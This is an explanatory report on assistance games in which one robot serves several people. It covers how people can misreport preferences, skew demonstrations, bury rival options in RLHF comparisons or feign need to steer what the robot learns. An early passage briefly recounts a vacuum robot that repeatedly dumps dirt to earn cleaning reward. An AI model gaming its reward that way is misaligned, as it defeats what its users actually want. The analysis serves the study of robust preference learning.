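# When one robot serves several people: strategic behaviour, feigned need and the rules proposed against them

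## From one person to several: how helping becomes a game

A multi-principal assistance game is a mathematical model of a robot that serves several people and must work out what each of them wants from how they behave. In economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another party acts. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in 2020 as an extension of the assistance game, in which one robot helps one person. A person who has the robot to herself gains by letting it learn her wishes as accurately as possible. But in a group whose members want different things, she may do better by misleading it about what she wants, because the robot's choices now depend on everybody's wishes.

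### Rewards and how a robot learns them

Suppose a robot keeps house for one person, Ana. A Markov decision process describes its work as a series of steps. At each step the home is in some state (dishes in the sink, battery half full, Ana asleep), the robot takes an action, and a new state follows with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action, high for a clean kitchen and low for a broken plate. A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy specifies the robot's action in each state, and planning is the search for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

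All of this assumes that somebody has written down the right reward function, which is hard. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to get round this by running planning backwards. The robot watches Ana and computes a reward function under which her behaviour would make sense. Most versions allow for mistakes by assuming that she picks better actions more often than worse ones, but not always the best. The robot should not adopt this reward function as its own, though. On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the 2016 paper, gave the example of a robot that watches somebody's morning routine, adopts the inferred reward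 function, and then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. A useful robot would instead make the coffee while the person washes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, learns what people want by asking them instead of watching them. Ana sees two ways of loading the dishwasher and says which is better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) adopts the usual statistical model, in which the chance that she prefers the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards she attaches to the two. A program fits a reward function to many such answers, then trains a policy to score well on it. Chatbot developers use this method with paid annotators in Ana's place. It has known weaknesses even when everyone answers in good faith. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) points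 out that annotators sometimes approve of unhelpful answers that merely look good, and that training on ratings of single answers discourages a system from asking what the user meant.

### The assistance game

In both methods the human is a source of data, outside the problem the robot is solving. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include her in it. They define a two-player game called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which other writers usually call the assistance game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, rules for how the state changes, a discount factor, and a reward function with an unknown part, θ, that stands for what the human wants. θ is drawn at random at the start. Only the human ever observes it, but both players know how likely each value was beforehand. At each step both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which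 is the human's. The robot keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, called its belief.

Because the human and the robot have identical payoffs, nobody has to instruct the human to teach or the robot to learn. Each raises the shared reward by doing so. A small example in the 2016 paper shows that teaching can even be worth a sacrifice. Ana and her robot make paperclips, which she values at θ each, and staples, which she values at 1 − θ each. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

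Let θ be 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. If she were alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples, and assumes that she acts as if she were alone, infers only that θ is below one half and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, it infers that she is about indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The sacrifice is worthwhile until 92 staples are worth as much to her as 51 of each, which happens at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92. Between those two values she does better to make one of each, even when another pair would be worth more to her in itself.

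Her choice is a best response, meaning the choice that serves a player best given what the other player does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea in a simulated grid navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator who behaved as if alone went straight to the most valuable spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little except where that spot was. Demonstrations computed to inform the robot also passed through the other valuable areas, and the robot then performed better. The humans in this experiment were programs, so it shows how people would benefit from demonstrating but not whether they actually do it that way.

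A robot that ignores the possibility that a person is teaching it can also be impossible to correct. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. For the shape the human wants, the only useful next move is to place a block at the side. For the other shape, a block at the side or on top would work equally well. Suppose the robot initially gives the right shape probability b, and the human places a block at the side. If the robot assumes that she acts as if alone, it expects her to make that move with certainty if she wants the right shape and with probability one half if she wants the other. It therefore raises the probability of the right shape to 2b/(1 + b). If b is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top would make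 matters worse, so she has no move that corrects the robot. The robot can avoid this error by assuming that she chooses her moves to be understood, because somebody who wanted the other shape would have put the block on top, which fits only that shape.

### How far one-person games can be solved

Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player problem reduces to a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see the whole state, but this simpler problem is still hard. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and found teaching behaviour in the solutions to larger games. Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, observe that existing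 work often assumes the human is perfectly rational and knows what the robot currently believes about her.

In the largest demonstration in these sources, Laidlaw and colleagues used a method called AssistanceZero to train an assistant that helps one person build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals; this one has more than 10⁴⁰⁰. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to build little or nothing, because early in training most of its guesses were wrong and reduced its reward. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing what to build. One part of a neural network predicts the finished house, another predicts the person's next action, and a search procedure uses both predictions to choose what to build.

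When paired with a simulated builder, the assistant built about 26% of the house, and the builder's own actions fell from 245 to 179. Real participants also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. They rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. These results are good evidence that the one-person game is no longer confined to toy problems. However, the assistant was trained with a fixed model of a builder, derived from 18 recorded sessions with five people who only wanted their houses finished, and nobody in the experiment had a reason to mislead it.

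Later work has turned to language models and to theory. *AssistanceZero* ends by proposing to train language-model assistants in this way, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies an assistance game to assistants that converse with a user simulated by another language model. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who play the same game many times and have to work out a shared code as they go. Their algorithms run in reasonable time and guarantee, over a long run, about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best joint plan would have achieved. They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee more, unless two classes of problems that computer scientists believe to be different are the same. So a human and a robot can misunderstand each other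 even though they want exactly the same thing, and when the robot serves several people, those people also want different things.

### Several principals

The 2016 paper suggested a next step, a robot that tries to maximise the collective good of a group of humans with competing objectives. Hadfield-Menell later described CIRL to AXRP as the simplest base case, and said that the game people really face involves many people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a workshop paper from the summer of 2020, took that next step. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) revised and extended the workshop paper that December.

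Both papers describe the general game in words, as one robot acting for N people whose preferences may differ widely, and give exact definitions for a version in which the people first demonstrate and the robot then acts. (In longer interactions the people and the robot may keep adapting to each other.) The version has these parts:

- a world with states, actions and rules of change, but no reward function of its own;
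- N people, each with a private reward function Rᵢ that the robot does not know;
- a demonstration τᵢ from each person, meaning a sequence of states and actions;
- a procedure g that turns the N demonstrations into behaviour by the robot, possibly with an element of chance;
- a welfare function W, which combines the people's rewards into a single number.

The robot seeks a course of action τ that maximises W(R₁(τ), …, R_N(τ)). Person i seeks a demonstration τᵢ that maximises the expected value of Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ)), where τ₋ᵢ is everyone else's demonstrations. If the demonstration itself benefits or harms the person who gives it, her goal also includes the term β·Rᵢ(τᵢ), where β is the weight she gives those direct results relative to the robot's later behaviour. In the office-supplies example β is 1, because Ana keeps the items she makes.

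Fickinger and colleagues mention two welfare functions, the sum of the rewards and the smallest of them, which philosophers call utilitarian and egalitarian. An invented example shows how they can lead to different choices. Three people share a flat with one thermostat. Two like 18 degrees and one likes 24, and each loses the square of the difference between the actual temperature and their favourite. The sum of the rewards is highest at the average, 20 degrees, where the losses are 4, 4 and 16. The smallest reward is highest at 21 degrees, where everybody loses 9. Compared with 20 degrees, this is better for the person who likes warmth but raises the total loss from 24 to 27.

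With a single person, W depends only on R₁, so the robot and the person pursue the same objective. The same is true if N people all have the same reward function. In every other case the robot pursues W while each person pursues only her own Rᵢ, and the game is "no longer fully cooperative", as Fickinger and colleagues put it. The conflict is between the robot's principals, since the robot has no wishes of its own, unlike the employee in the conflict between employer and employee that economists usually study. Fickinger and colleagues note in the summer paper that even people who demonstrate independently are in a game with one another, because each has a stake in what the robot does afterwards and the robot bases that on all the demonstrations together.

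The one-person theory also shows that even honest teachers demonstrate things they would not do alone, as Ana did when she made a paperclip that she did not particularly want. The robot therefore cannot defend itself by distrusting everyone who does this, even though that might seem a natural defence.

### Best responses, equilibria and honest reports

A second, smaller example, also devised for this report, introduces the terms from game theory. Ana likes 18 degrees and her flatmate Ben likes 22. As before, each loses the square of the difference between the actual temperature and their favourite. The robot asks both for their favourite temperature, takes the answers at face value, and maximises the sum of the rewards by setting the average of the two answers. Each person considers two answers, the true one and one that exaggerates by four degrees. Each cell gives the temperature, then Ana's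 payoff, then Ben's.

| | Ben reports 22 (true) | Ben reports 26 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana reports 18 (true)** | 20 degrees: −4, −4 | 22 degrees: −16, 0 |
| **Ana reports 14** | 18 degrees: 0, −16 | 20 degrees: −4, −4 |

If Ben tells the truth, Ana does best by reporting 14, which gets her 0 instead of −4. If Ben reports 26, she still does best by reporting 14, which gets her −4 instead of −16. A dominant strategy is one that serves a player at least as well as any other, whatever the others do. In this table, reporting 14 is dominant for Ana and, by the same reasoning, reporting 26 is dominant for Ben. The lower right cell is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* describes this as a situation in which each player's action is the best one given what he or she expects of the others, and those expectations are correct.

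Dominance is a strong condition, and a slight change to the rules removes it. If both people can name any temperature, Ana's best report is 36 minus Ben's, so she has to guess his before choosing her own. His best report is 44 minus hers. No pair of numbers satisfies both equations, so Ana has a reason to keep going lower and Ben to keep going higher until they reach the ends of the scale.

A rule is strategyproof if honest reporting is a dominant strategy for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this to RLHF by requiring that no person can raise her own expected reward by answering according to false preferences, whatever data the others supply. They also define a weaker form, in which lying can gain her at most a small amount ε. Fickinger and colleagues use a related notion, the "straightforward" mechanism, which requires only that everyone has a dominant strategy, honest or not.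 The difference matters in the table, where each flatmate's dominant strategy is dishonest.

Averaging is not strategyproof. A rule that always sets the temperature Ana asks for is strategyproof, because Ana has no reason to lie and Ben's answer changes nothing, but it leaves Ben with −16 every evening. Strategyproofness alone is therefore not a good enough reason to choose a rule.

In the lower right cell, where both lie, the flat is at 20 degrees, just as it would be if both had been honest. Lying still does harm in two ways. If only one of them lies, the total loss doubles from 8 to 16. The robot also now has 14 degrees on record for Ana, so on an evening when she is home alone it will set 14, giving her a loss of 16. She may well anticipate this. If she spends one evening alone for every evening with Ben, reporting 14 gains her at most 12 on the shared evening and loses her 16 on the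 other, so honest reporting becomes her dominant strategy. The robot's rule is the same as before, but her report now has consequences for her that do not depend on Ben.

### Weighing wishes and learning them

The phrase "what the group wants" covers two questions. The first is how to weigh conflicting wishes once they are known, for instance whether three flatmates whose favourite temperatures are 18, 18 and 24 degrees should have 20 or 21. Economists and philosophers have argued about this for more than two hundred years, in what is now called social choice theory, and no amount of data about the flatmates will settle it. The second is how the robot can learn those favourites when each flatmate can see that reporting a different number would serve them better. Research on the first question often treats the second as solved. Kleine Buening and colleagues review methods that train a single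 system on feedback from people who disagree, some of which maximise total welfare and others the welfare of the worst-off, and find that all of them assume truthful answers.

The subject here is the second question, which remains even after everyone has agreed on W. The choice of W still affects it, because W determines which lies benefit the person telling them and how large those lies have to be. In the flat of three, the person who likes 24 degrees can get exactly that under either welfare function if the other two are honest. Under the sum, the robot averages the three reports, so the person has to claim a favourite of 36 degrees, which might look suspicious. Under the minimum, the robot uses only the highest and lowest reports, and claiming 30 is enough. A rule that protects whoever is worst off also gives people a reason to seem worse off than they are, for example by pretending to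 need help.

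## How one person can steer what the robot learns

In the thermostat example, Ana could move the average by naming a false temperature. People who teach a robot by demonstration don't give it a number, but the standard way of pooling their demonstrations also amounts to taking an average, and anyone who can predict what the others will show can move it.

### Matching the average demonstration

Suppose a robot learns how to divide each hour of housework between the kitchen and the garden by watching each flatmate do an hour of chores. It summarises a demonstration τ by its feature counts φ(τ), a list of numbers that records how much of each relevant thing the demonstration contains. Here the counts are the shares of the hour spent in the kitchen and in the garden, so (0.6, 0.4) means 36 minutes in the kitchen and 24 in the garden. The robot assumes that the reward is linear in these features,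 which means that the reward is ω·φ(τ), the sum of the counts after each is multiplied by its weight in ω.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning allows for mistakes by assuming that a person gives demonstration τ with a probability proportional to exp(ω·φ(τ)). The robot that Fickinger and colleagues analyse pools all N demonstrations as if they came from one person, and looks for the weights ω that make the whole set most probable. The logarithm of that probability is

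Σᵢ ω·φ(τᵢ) − N log Z(ω),

where Z(ω) is the sum of exp(ω·φ(τ)) over all possible demonstrations. Now raise the weight on kitchen time very slightly. The first term grows at a rate equal to the total kitchen time in the N demonstrations. The second grows at N times the kitchen time that the model expects of a person with those weights. At the maximum the two rates are equal, and the same holds for every other feature, so

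E[φ] = (φ(τ₁) + … + φ(τ_N)) / N.

The fitted model predicts behaviour with the same feature counts as the average demonstration. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that if there is one demonstrator and her true reward is linear in the features, a robot that matches her feature counts earns exactly the reward she would have earned. This holds even if the robot has her weights wrong. With N demonstrators, however, the robot matches a mixture of their demonstrations, and each person controls 1/N of that mixture.

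If person i wants the robot to end up with the counts φ*, she can solve the equation for her own demonstration:

φ(τᵢ) = N·φ* − Σ_{j≠i} φ(τⱼ).

When a robot averages the demonstrations of N people, one of them can steer it to the counts she wants by demonstrating N times those counts minus the sum of everyone else's. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each demonstrate how to spend an hour, and the first number in each pair is the share spent in the kitchen. Ben shows (0.6, 0.4), and Ana wants the robot to do (0.8, 0.2). If she honestly demonstrates her ideal, the robot settles on (0.7, 0.3). If she instead demonstrates 2 × (0.8, 0.2) − (0.6, 0.4) = (1.0, 0.0), by spending the whole hour in the kitchen, the robot settles on the (0.8, 0.2) she wants.

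The example depends on Ana wanting a mixture of kitchen and garden time. If she valued every minute in the kitchen above every minute in the garden, her ideal would be (1.0, 0.0), and no other demonstration would serve her better. The same is true of anyone whose reward is linear in the features, as long as the robot reproduces the average exactly. That person's reward from the robot is then the average of their rewards for the N demonstrations, so they do best by demonstrating the behaviour they like most.

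However, if the robot takes the fitted weights as its reward function and looks for the policy that maximises it, a small change in the average can have a large effect. Suppose the example also includes a hall and a third flatmate, Cara. Ana values an hour's work in the hall at 1, in the kitchen at 0.9 and in the garden at 0, and cares only about what the robot does later. Ben demonstrates the kitchen and Cara the garden. If Ana honestly demonstrates the hall, the three rooms tie and the robot picks one at random, which is worth 0.63 to her on average. If she demonstrates the kitchen instead, the robot works only there, which is worth 0.9 to her.

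### When the target is out of reach

In larger groups the target is often impossible to demonstrate. If Ana has nine flatmates and each of them shows (0.6, 0.4), her target is 10 × (0.8, 0.2) − 9 × (0.6, 0.4) = (2.6, −1.6), which would require spending 156 minutes of an hour in the kitchen. Fickinger and colleagues have the manipulator choose the feasible demonstration closest to the target, by the sum of the squared differences. For Ana that is again an hour in the kitchen. It moves the robot to (0.64, 0.36), while an honest demonstration would have moved it to (0.62, 0.38). Because one demonstration can contain only so much, her influence shrinks as the group grows.

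The ceiling also matters when several people are strategic. In the example of the two flatmates, suppose Ben's true ideal is (0.6, 0.4) and he expects Ana to spend her hour in the kitchen. He can then demonstrate (0.2, 0.8), which brings the average back to his ideal. Ana would have to go beyond (1.0, 0.0) to pull the average towards her own ideal, which is impossible, so the two demonstrations form a Nash equilibrium in which Ben gets everything he wants. The robot also learns less about Ana, because anyone who wanted more than 60% of the work done in the kitchen would have given the same demonstration.

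Exaggeration is also risky. If Ana expects Ben to show (0.6, 0.4) but he shows (0.8, 0.2), her hour in the kitchen leads the robot to learn (0.9, 0.1), when an honest demonstration would have given her exactly what she wanted.

### Computing the best lie

In their summer paper, Fickinger and colleagues tried the attack on a simulated 5-by-6 grid with three features. Two simulated people each gave one 40-step demonstration. The robot pooled the demonstrations, fitted one reward function and followed the best policy for it. The second person had the weights (0.9, 1, 0), so she slightly preferred the second feature to the first and did not care about the third. A program searched for her best demonstration, considering both the reward she collected on the way and the distance from her target.

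Her best response was to be honest when her partner had the weights (1, 0, 0), but not when her partner had the weights (0, 0, 1). This is probably because the first partner wanted something she valued almost as much as her own favourite, while the second drew the robot towards squares that were worth nothing to her. Her best demonstration therefore depends on who else is demonstrating, which is why Fickinger and colleagues conclude that this way of learning is not straightforward. The evidence covers only two pairings, and the program was heuristic because it aimed at feature counts and not directly at the reward from the robot's final policy. The results give little indication of how often lying helps, or by how much.

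A computer can easily find such a demonstration. This matters because some voting researchers have hoped that people would stay honest if a useful lie were too hard to compute. The program solves for the probability that the person is in a given square and takes a given action at a given step. With five possible actions at each step, this makes 30 × 5 × 40 = 6,000 unknowns and avoids a search through all 5⁴⁰, or about 10²⁸, sequences of 40 actions. The feature counts are weighted sums of these probabilities, and the rules of movement are linear equations between them, so the task is to minimise a sum of squares under linear constraints. Standard methods do this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. In their December paper, Fickinger and colleagues report that the computation took very little time, and they conclude that computational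 difficulty is no barrier to manipulating methods of this family.

The manipulator still needs to know how the robot learns and what the others' demonstrations add up to. Even without a program, she can follow a rough version of the strategy by acting as if she liked or disliked things more than she does, but she risks overshooting.

### Comparisons and the Borda count

People can also steer the pooled comparisons used in RLHF, even though they only choose between two outputs and cannot exaggerate a demonstration. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the people answering disagree and the system does not know who gave which answer, the fitted reward function ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option wins a comparison with another. In an election, this corresponds to giving an option one point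 for every option that a voter ranks below it.

The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and no restriction on the scores the system can assign. It relies on a balance much like the one for demonstrations. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number in the data (apart from a small correction if the method penalises large scores). An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

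The Borda count rewards people for burying a rival to their favourite option, which means ranking it lower than they really see it. In another invented example, a robot chooses one of four dinners for three flatmates. Ben and Cara both rank curry first, then pasta, soup and salad. Ana agrees, except that she puts pasta ahead of curry. Each flatmate compares all six pairs of dinners once.

| Dinner | Wins if Ana is honest | Wins if Ana buries curry |
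|---|---|---|
| Curry | 8 | 6 |
| Pasta | 7 | 7 |
| Soup | 3 | 4 |
| Salad | 0 | 1 |

Ana gets pasta by claiming that she would rather have soup or salad than curry. Her answers about pasta are true, so a check of her choice between pasta and curry, the two serious contenders, would find nothing wrong. Even with her false answers in the data, curry beats each of the other dinners by two votes to one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, points out that RLHF inherits a known flaw of the Borda count, which does not always choose the option that beats every other one head to head. The lie works only because the list includes soup and salad, which Ana can falsely rank above curry.

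Siththaranjan and colleagues took the incentive to misreport from the literature on elections and did not test it on annotators. Real feedback is also messier than an election. The survey cites Dai and Fleisig's observation that there are a vast number of possible outputs and that the model changes while the data come in, so an annotator may not know which rival output to rank falsely low.

Not every such lie harms the group. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot for college applicants that learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few who need it. The Borda count does not measure how strongly people feel. A poor student who lied by ranking the other content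 too low might well raise total welfare, but somebody with almost nothing at stake could tell the same lie.

Whether burying helps the person who does it also depends on how the system uses the scores. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that chooses between two options at a time, picking each with a probability that matches the pooled answers. Asked to choose between curry and pasta, it would serve curry two times out of three. Ana's false answer about curry and soup would then matter only on evenings when the choice was between those two, and it would get her soup more often than she wants. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in this setting if rewards are linear, people make no random errors and the system meets the same mix of questions in use as in training.

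This narrows the claim that RLHF gives people a reason to lie but does not refute it, because the setting excludes systems that search many outputs for the highest-scoring one. The pattern is the same for demonstrations. When rewards are linear, people have no reason to lie to a robot that reproduces the group's average behaviour, but they can have one if the robot maximises the fitted reward.

### One labeller against ten

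One alternative to pooling is to estimate a separate reward function for each person and combine the estimates openly. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined two methods that do this. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises the sum of the estimated rewards and is cautious where data are thin. MaxMin-RLHF maximises the reward of whoever is worst off. Two small examples show that neither method is strategyproof, even with perfect estimates.

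Suppose there are two labellers and two possible outputs, a and b. Output a contains half a unit of each of two features, and b contains three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. The first labeller cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and the second labeller cares only about the second feature, with weights (0, 1). If both are honest, a is worth ½ to each of them and 1 in total, while b is worth ¾ in total, so Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses a. If the first labeller instead answers as if her weights were (1, −1), a appears to be worth nothing to her. The apparent totals become ½ for a and ¾ for b, so the system switches to b. Her real reward rises from ½ to ¾, while the real total falls from 1 to ¾. The same lie works on MaxMin-RLHF when the second labeller's weights are (½, ½). That method favours whoever is worst off, and the first labeller appears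 to get nothing from a, so it chooses b.

In the worst case the loss is far greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller can make the policy learned by Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. In a version of their construction with illustrative numbers, ten labellers value the first of three features at 1 per unit, an eleventh values the second at 1 per unit, and nobody values the third. The system accepts weights of up to 10.

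- Output a contains 0.9999 units of the first feature and nothing else, so its true total value is 9.999.
- Output b contains 0.01 units of the second feature and 0.99995 units of the third, so its true total value is 0.01.

If everyone is honest, the system chooses a, and the eleventh labeller gets nothing. Exaggerating her real taste wouldn't help, because b contains so little of the second feature that even a weight of 10 would make it worth only 0.1. Instead she pretends to value the third feature at 10. Output b now appears to be worth 9.9995, slightly more than a, and the system chooses it. Total welfare falls from 9.999 to 0.01, and making the 0.01 smaller can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. In practice, a labeller who wanted answers to express a certain opinion might vote for every answer with bullet points, if that opinion appeared mostly in bulleted answers.

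The construction works because the ten honest labellers care so little, compared with the maximum the system allows, that one person can claim to care as much as all of them together. Scaling everyone's weights to the same length would defeat this lie in any group of three or more, but not in the two-person example, where the apparent totals would be 0.50 for a and 0.53 for b. The liar here also gains only 0.01, so even a slight reluctance to lie would stop her. The result is best read as a proof that honesty is not guaranteed, not as a forecast that people will lie. Gibbard's theorem shows that few methods do guarantee honesty, and these can achieve as little as 1/N of the best total welfare.

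### Mistakes, lies and sabotage

People also give false answers by mistake, but purely random mistakes do little harm when there are enough data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the errors in people's valuations are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, the fitted scores still rank the options by their true average value. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), between one sixth and one third of the labels had to be corrupted before the reward signal fell by half. The usual accuracy measure hardly changed as the signal fell, so developers could miss the damage.

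Real mistakes, however, can lean in particular directions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets. For 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. Such errors do not cancel out, but they are not strategic. A strategic labeller would answer differently if the others' answers or the rule for combining them changed, whereas a confused one would go on making the same mistakes.

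Strategic labellers are hard to tell from honest ones by their data. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that a liar answers just as someone who really had the false preferences would, including the occasional slip. In the statistical model, consistent answers also indicate strong preferences. In the example with eleven labellers, the eleventh hardly cares about the choice between a and b, so if she were honest she would prefer b in only about 50.2% of comparisons. When she lies, she chooses b practically every time. A filter that removed inconsistent labellers would therefore tend to keep her when she lies and drop her when she is honest.

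A saboteur, by contrast, wants the system to behave badly. Research on robustness usually assumes that somebody has corrupted a certain fraction of the data, and designs the learning method to limit the damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish this work from their own, which tries to make honesty the best choice. A limit on the corrupted fraction is of little use if everyone in the group has a reason to distort their answers, as both flatmates did with the thermostat. Making lies unprofitable, however, does not deter a person who is willing to accept a loss to cause harm.

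## Pretending to need help

In the examples so far, people lied about what they wanted. When a robot has limited time and must choose whom to help, people can also mislead it about what they are able to do. A robot that maximises the sum of people's rewards goes where its help adds most, and its help seems to add most for somebody who gets little done alone. A robot that maximises the smallest reward goes to whoever seems to be doing worst. In both cases Ana can attract the robot by feigning need, either by working below her ability or by claiming to be less able than she is.

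### Who has raised the problem

It is unclear who first raised feigned need as a problem for robots, but Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the first papers on assistance games, came close. His lecture slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*, list two related problems under the heading "One robot, many humans". One is the philosopher Robert Nozick's utility monster, a being whose joys and miseries are so much larger than everyone else's that a robot maximising total happiness gives it a grossly unequal share. Russell calls the other the Somalia problem. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) illustrates it with a household robot that leaves its owner to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. Neither problem involves lying, but *How to make AI that works, for us*, an article in the magazine Science Focus, warns that even if there are no real utility monsters, allocating help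 by total happiness can lead people to pretend.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell has spoken more generally about people steering a system, though not about people hiding an ability. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he described Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter messages and that a group of users set out to radicalise. He thought that systems which respond too readily to human input invite misuse when many people interact with them. He later told AXRP that some people deliberately avoid clicking on a link because the website would then show them more of the same.

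No study appears to have directly tested whether people feign need to get help from a robot. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) looks at the opposite behaviour, not asking for help when you need it. Some participants were reluctant to ask another person because they did not want to be a bother or because, as one put it, "they might think I am not capable". Twenty participants felt comfortable asking a robot for help, but only eight felt comfortable asking a human. If embarrassment also restrains people who would feign need, they may be more willing to try it with a robot.

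### A contest to look worse

Whether pretending to need help benefits someone depends on how long the robot sticks to its decision about whom to help. In an invented example, two flatmates, Ana and Ben, each have ten household tasks a week. Without help, Ana completes eight and Ben six. Partly done tasks count as fractions. The robot can do ten tasks a week perfectly. It watches for one week without helping, then takes over all the tasks of whichever flatmate completed fewer, and does so for a fixed number of weeks. Each flatmate knows what the other can do and cares only about their own tasks.

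If both work honestly, the robot helps Ben, and together they complete 8 + 10 = 18 tasks a week. If it helped Ana instead, they would complete 10 + 6 = 16. The robot's rule therefore works well as long as nobody tries to exploit it.

To get the robot, Ana has to complete slightly fewer than six tasks in the observed week, which means spoiling just over two. She then has ten tasks done each week instead of eight. If the robot commits for one week, she loses just over two tasks to gain two, so pretending leaves her slightly worse off. If it commits for two weeks, she gains four, so pretending leaves her better off as long as Ben stays honest. The flatmates' total for those two weeks falls from 36 to 32, not counting the tasks she spoiled in the observed week.

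The robot is worth more to Ben, at four tasks a week or eight over two weeks. If he expects Ana to complete just under six tasks, he does better by completing slightly fewer than she does. She then has a reason to go lower. The undercutting stops at four tasks, where Ana would spoil four tasks to gain a benefit worth four. Below that, she does better by giving up and completing all eight. But once she gives up, Ben no longer needs to spoil anything, and once he completes six again, she can undercut him by spoiling just over two. So with a two-week commitment, no pair of fixed choices is a Nash equilibrium.

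The situation resembles an all-pay auction, in which everybody pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Here the bids are spoiled tasks, and Ben has a head start of two because he completes two fewer tasks than Ana when both work honestly. The contest has an equilibrium if the flatmates choose at random. Ana works honestly three times out of four and otherwise spoils between two and four tasks, with every amount in that range equally likely. Ben works honestly half the time and otherwise spoils between zero and two.

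Neither Ana nor Ben can improve on this. If Ana spoils x tasks, between two and four, she wins the robot with probability x/4. The robot is worth four tasks to her, so she expects to gain the x tasks she spoiled and does no better than by working honestly. If Ben spoils y tasks, between zero and two, he wins with probability (6 + y)/8. The robot is worth eight tasks to him, so he expects to gain 6 + y tasks, and his expected net gain is six whatever y he chooses.

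Together the flatmates now gain six tasks on average, instead of the eight they would have gained by being honest. In 3 contests out of 16, the robot goes to Ana, who needs it less. Tossing a coin would also have gained them six on average (half of Ana's four plus half of Ben's eight), and the robot could have started a week earlier. With a three-week commitment there is more to win, so the flatmates spoil more and gain only eight tasks from the contest, compared with nine from the coin. Watching people before deciding whom to help can therefore do more harm than good. The calculation would change if the robot kept watching, because Ana would have to keep hiding her ability.

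### Inability, indifference or pretence

People can deliberately perform below their ability but not above it. Ana can misstate a preference, such as her favourite temperature, but Ben cannot complete eight tasks to look as able as Ana. Apart from luck, a good performance is therefore reliable evidence of ability, while a poor one may have causes other than low ability.

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied claims of this kind in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (1986). In their model, the truth about a person limits what that person can claim. They showed that, under a certain condition, a designer loses nothing by considering only rules that make honesty the best choice. Ability meets this condition because if Ana can pass for Ben, and Ben can pass for somebody weaker, then Ana can also pass for that weaker person.

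This limits what the robot can offer. Stronger people can get the help meant for weak performers by holding back, so honest work must leave them at least as well off as holding back would. If people lose nothing by holding back, they must expect at least as much benefit from the robot after a strong performance as after a weak one. The limit is looser if they do lose something. Fickinger and colleagues describe their own proposal, in which people lose something by giving a misleading demonstration, as a soft version of partial verification. In the example, Ana loses one task in the observed week for each task she hides. The help she receives over the whole commitment can therefore rise by up to one task's worth for each task by which her performance falls. The robot that takes over everything for the weaker flatmate breaks this limit, because a tiny difference in performance can decide who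 gets all the help.

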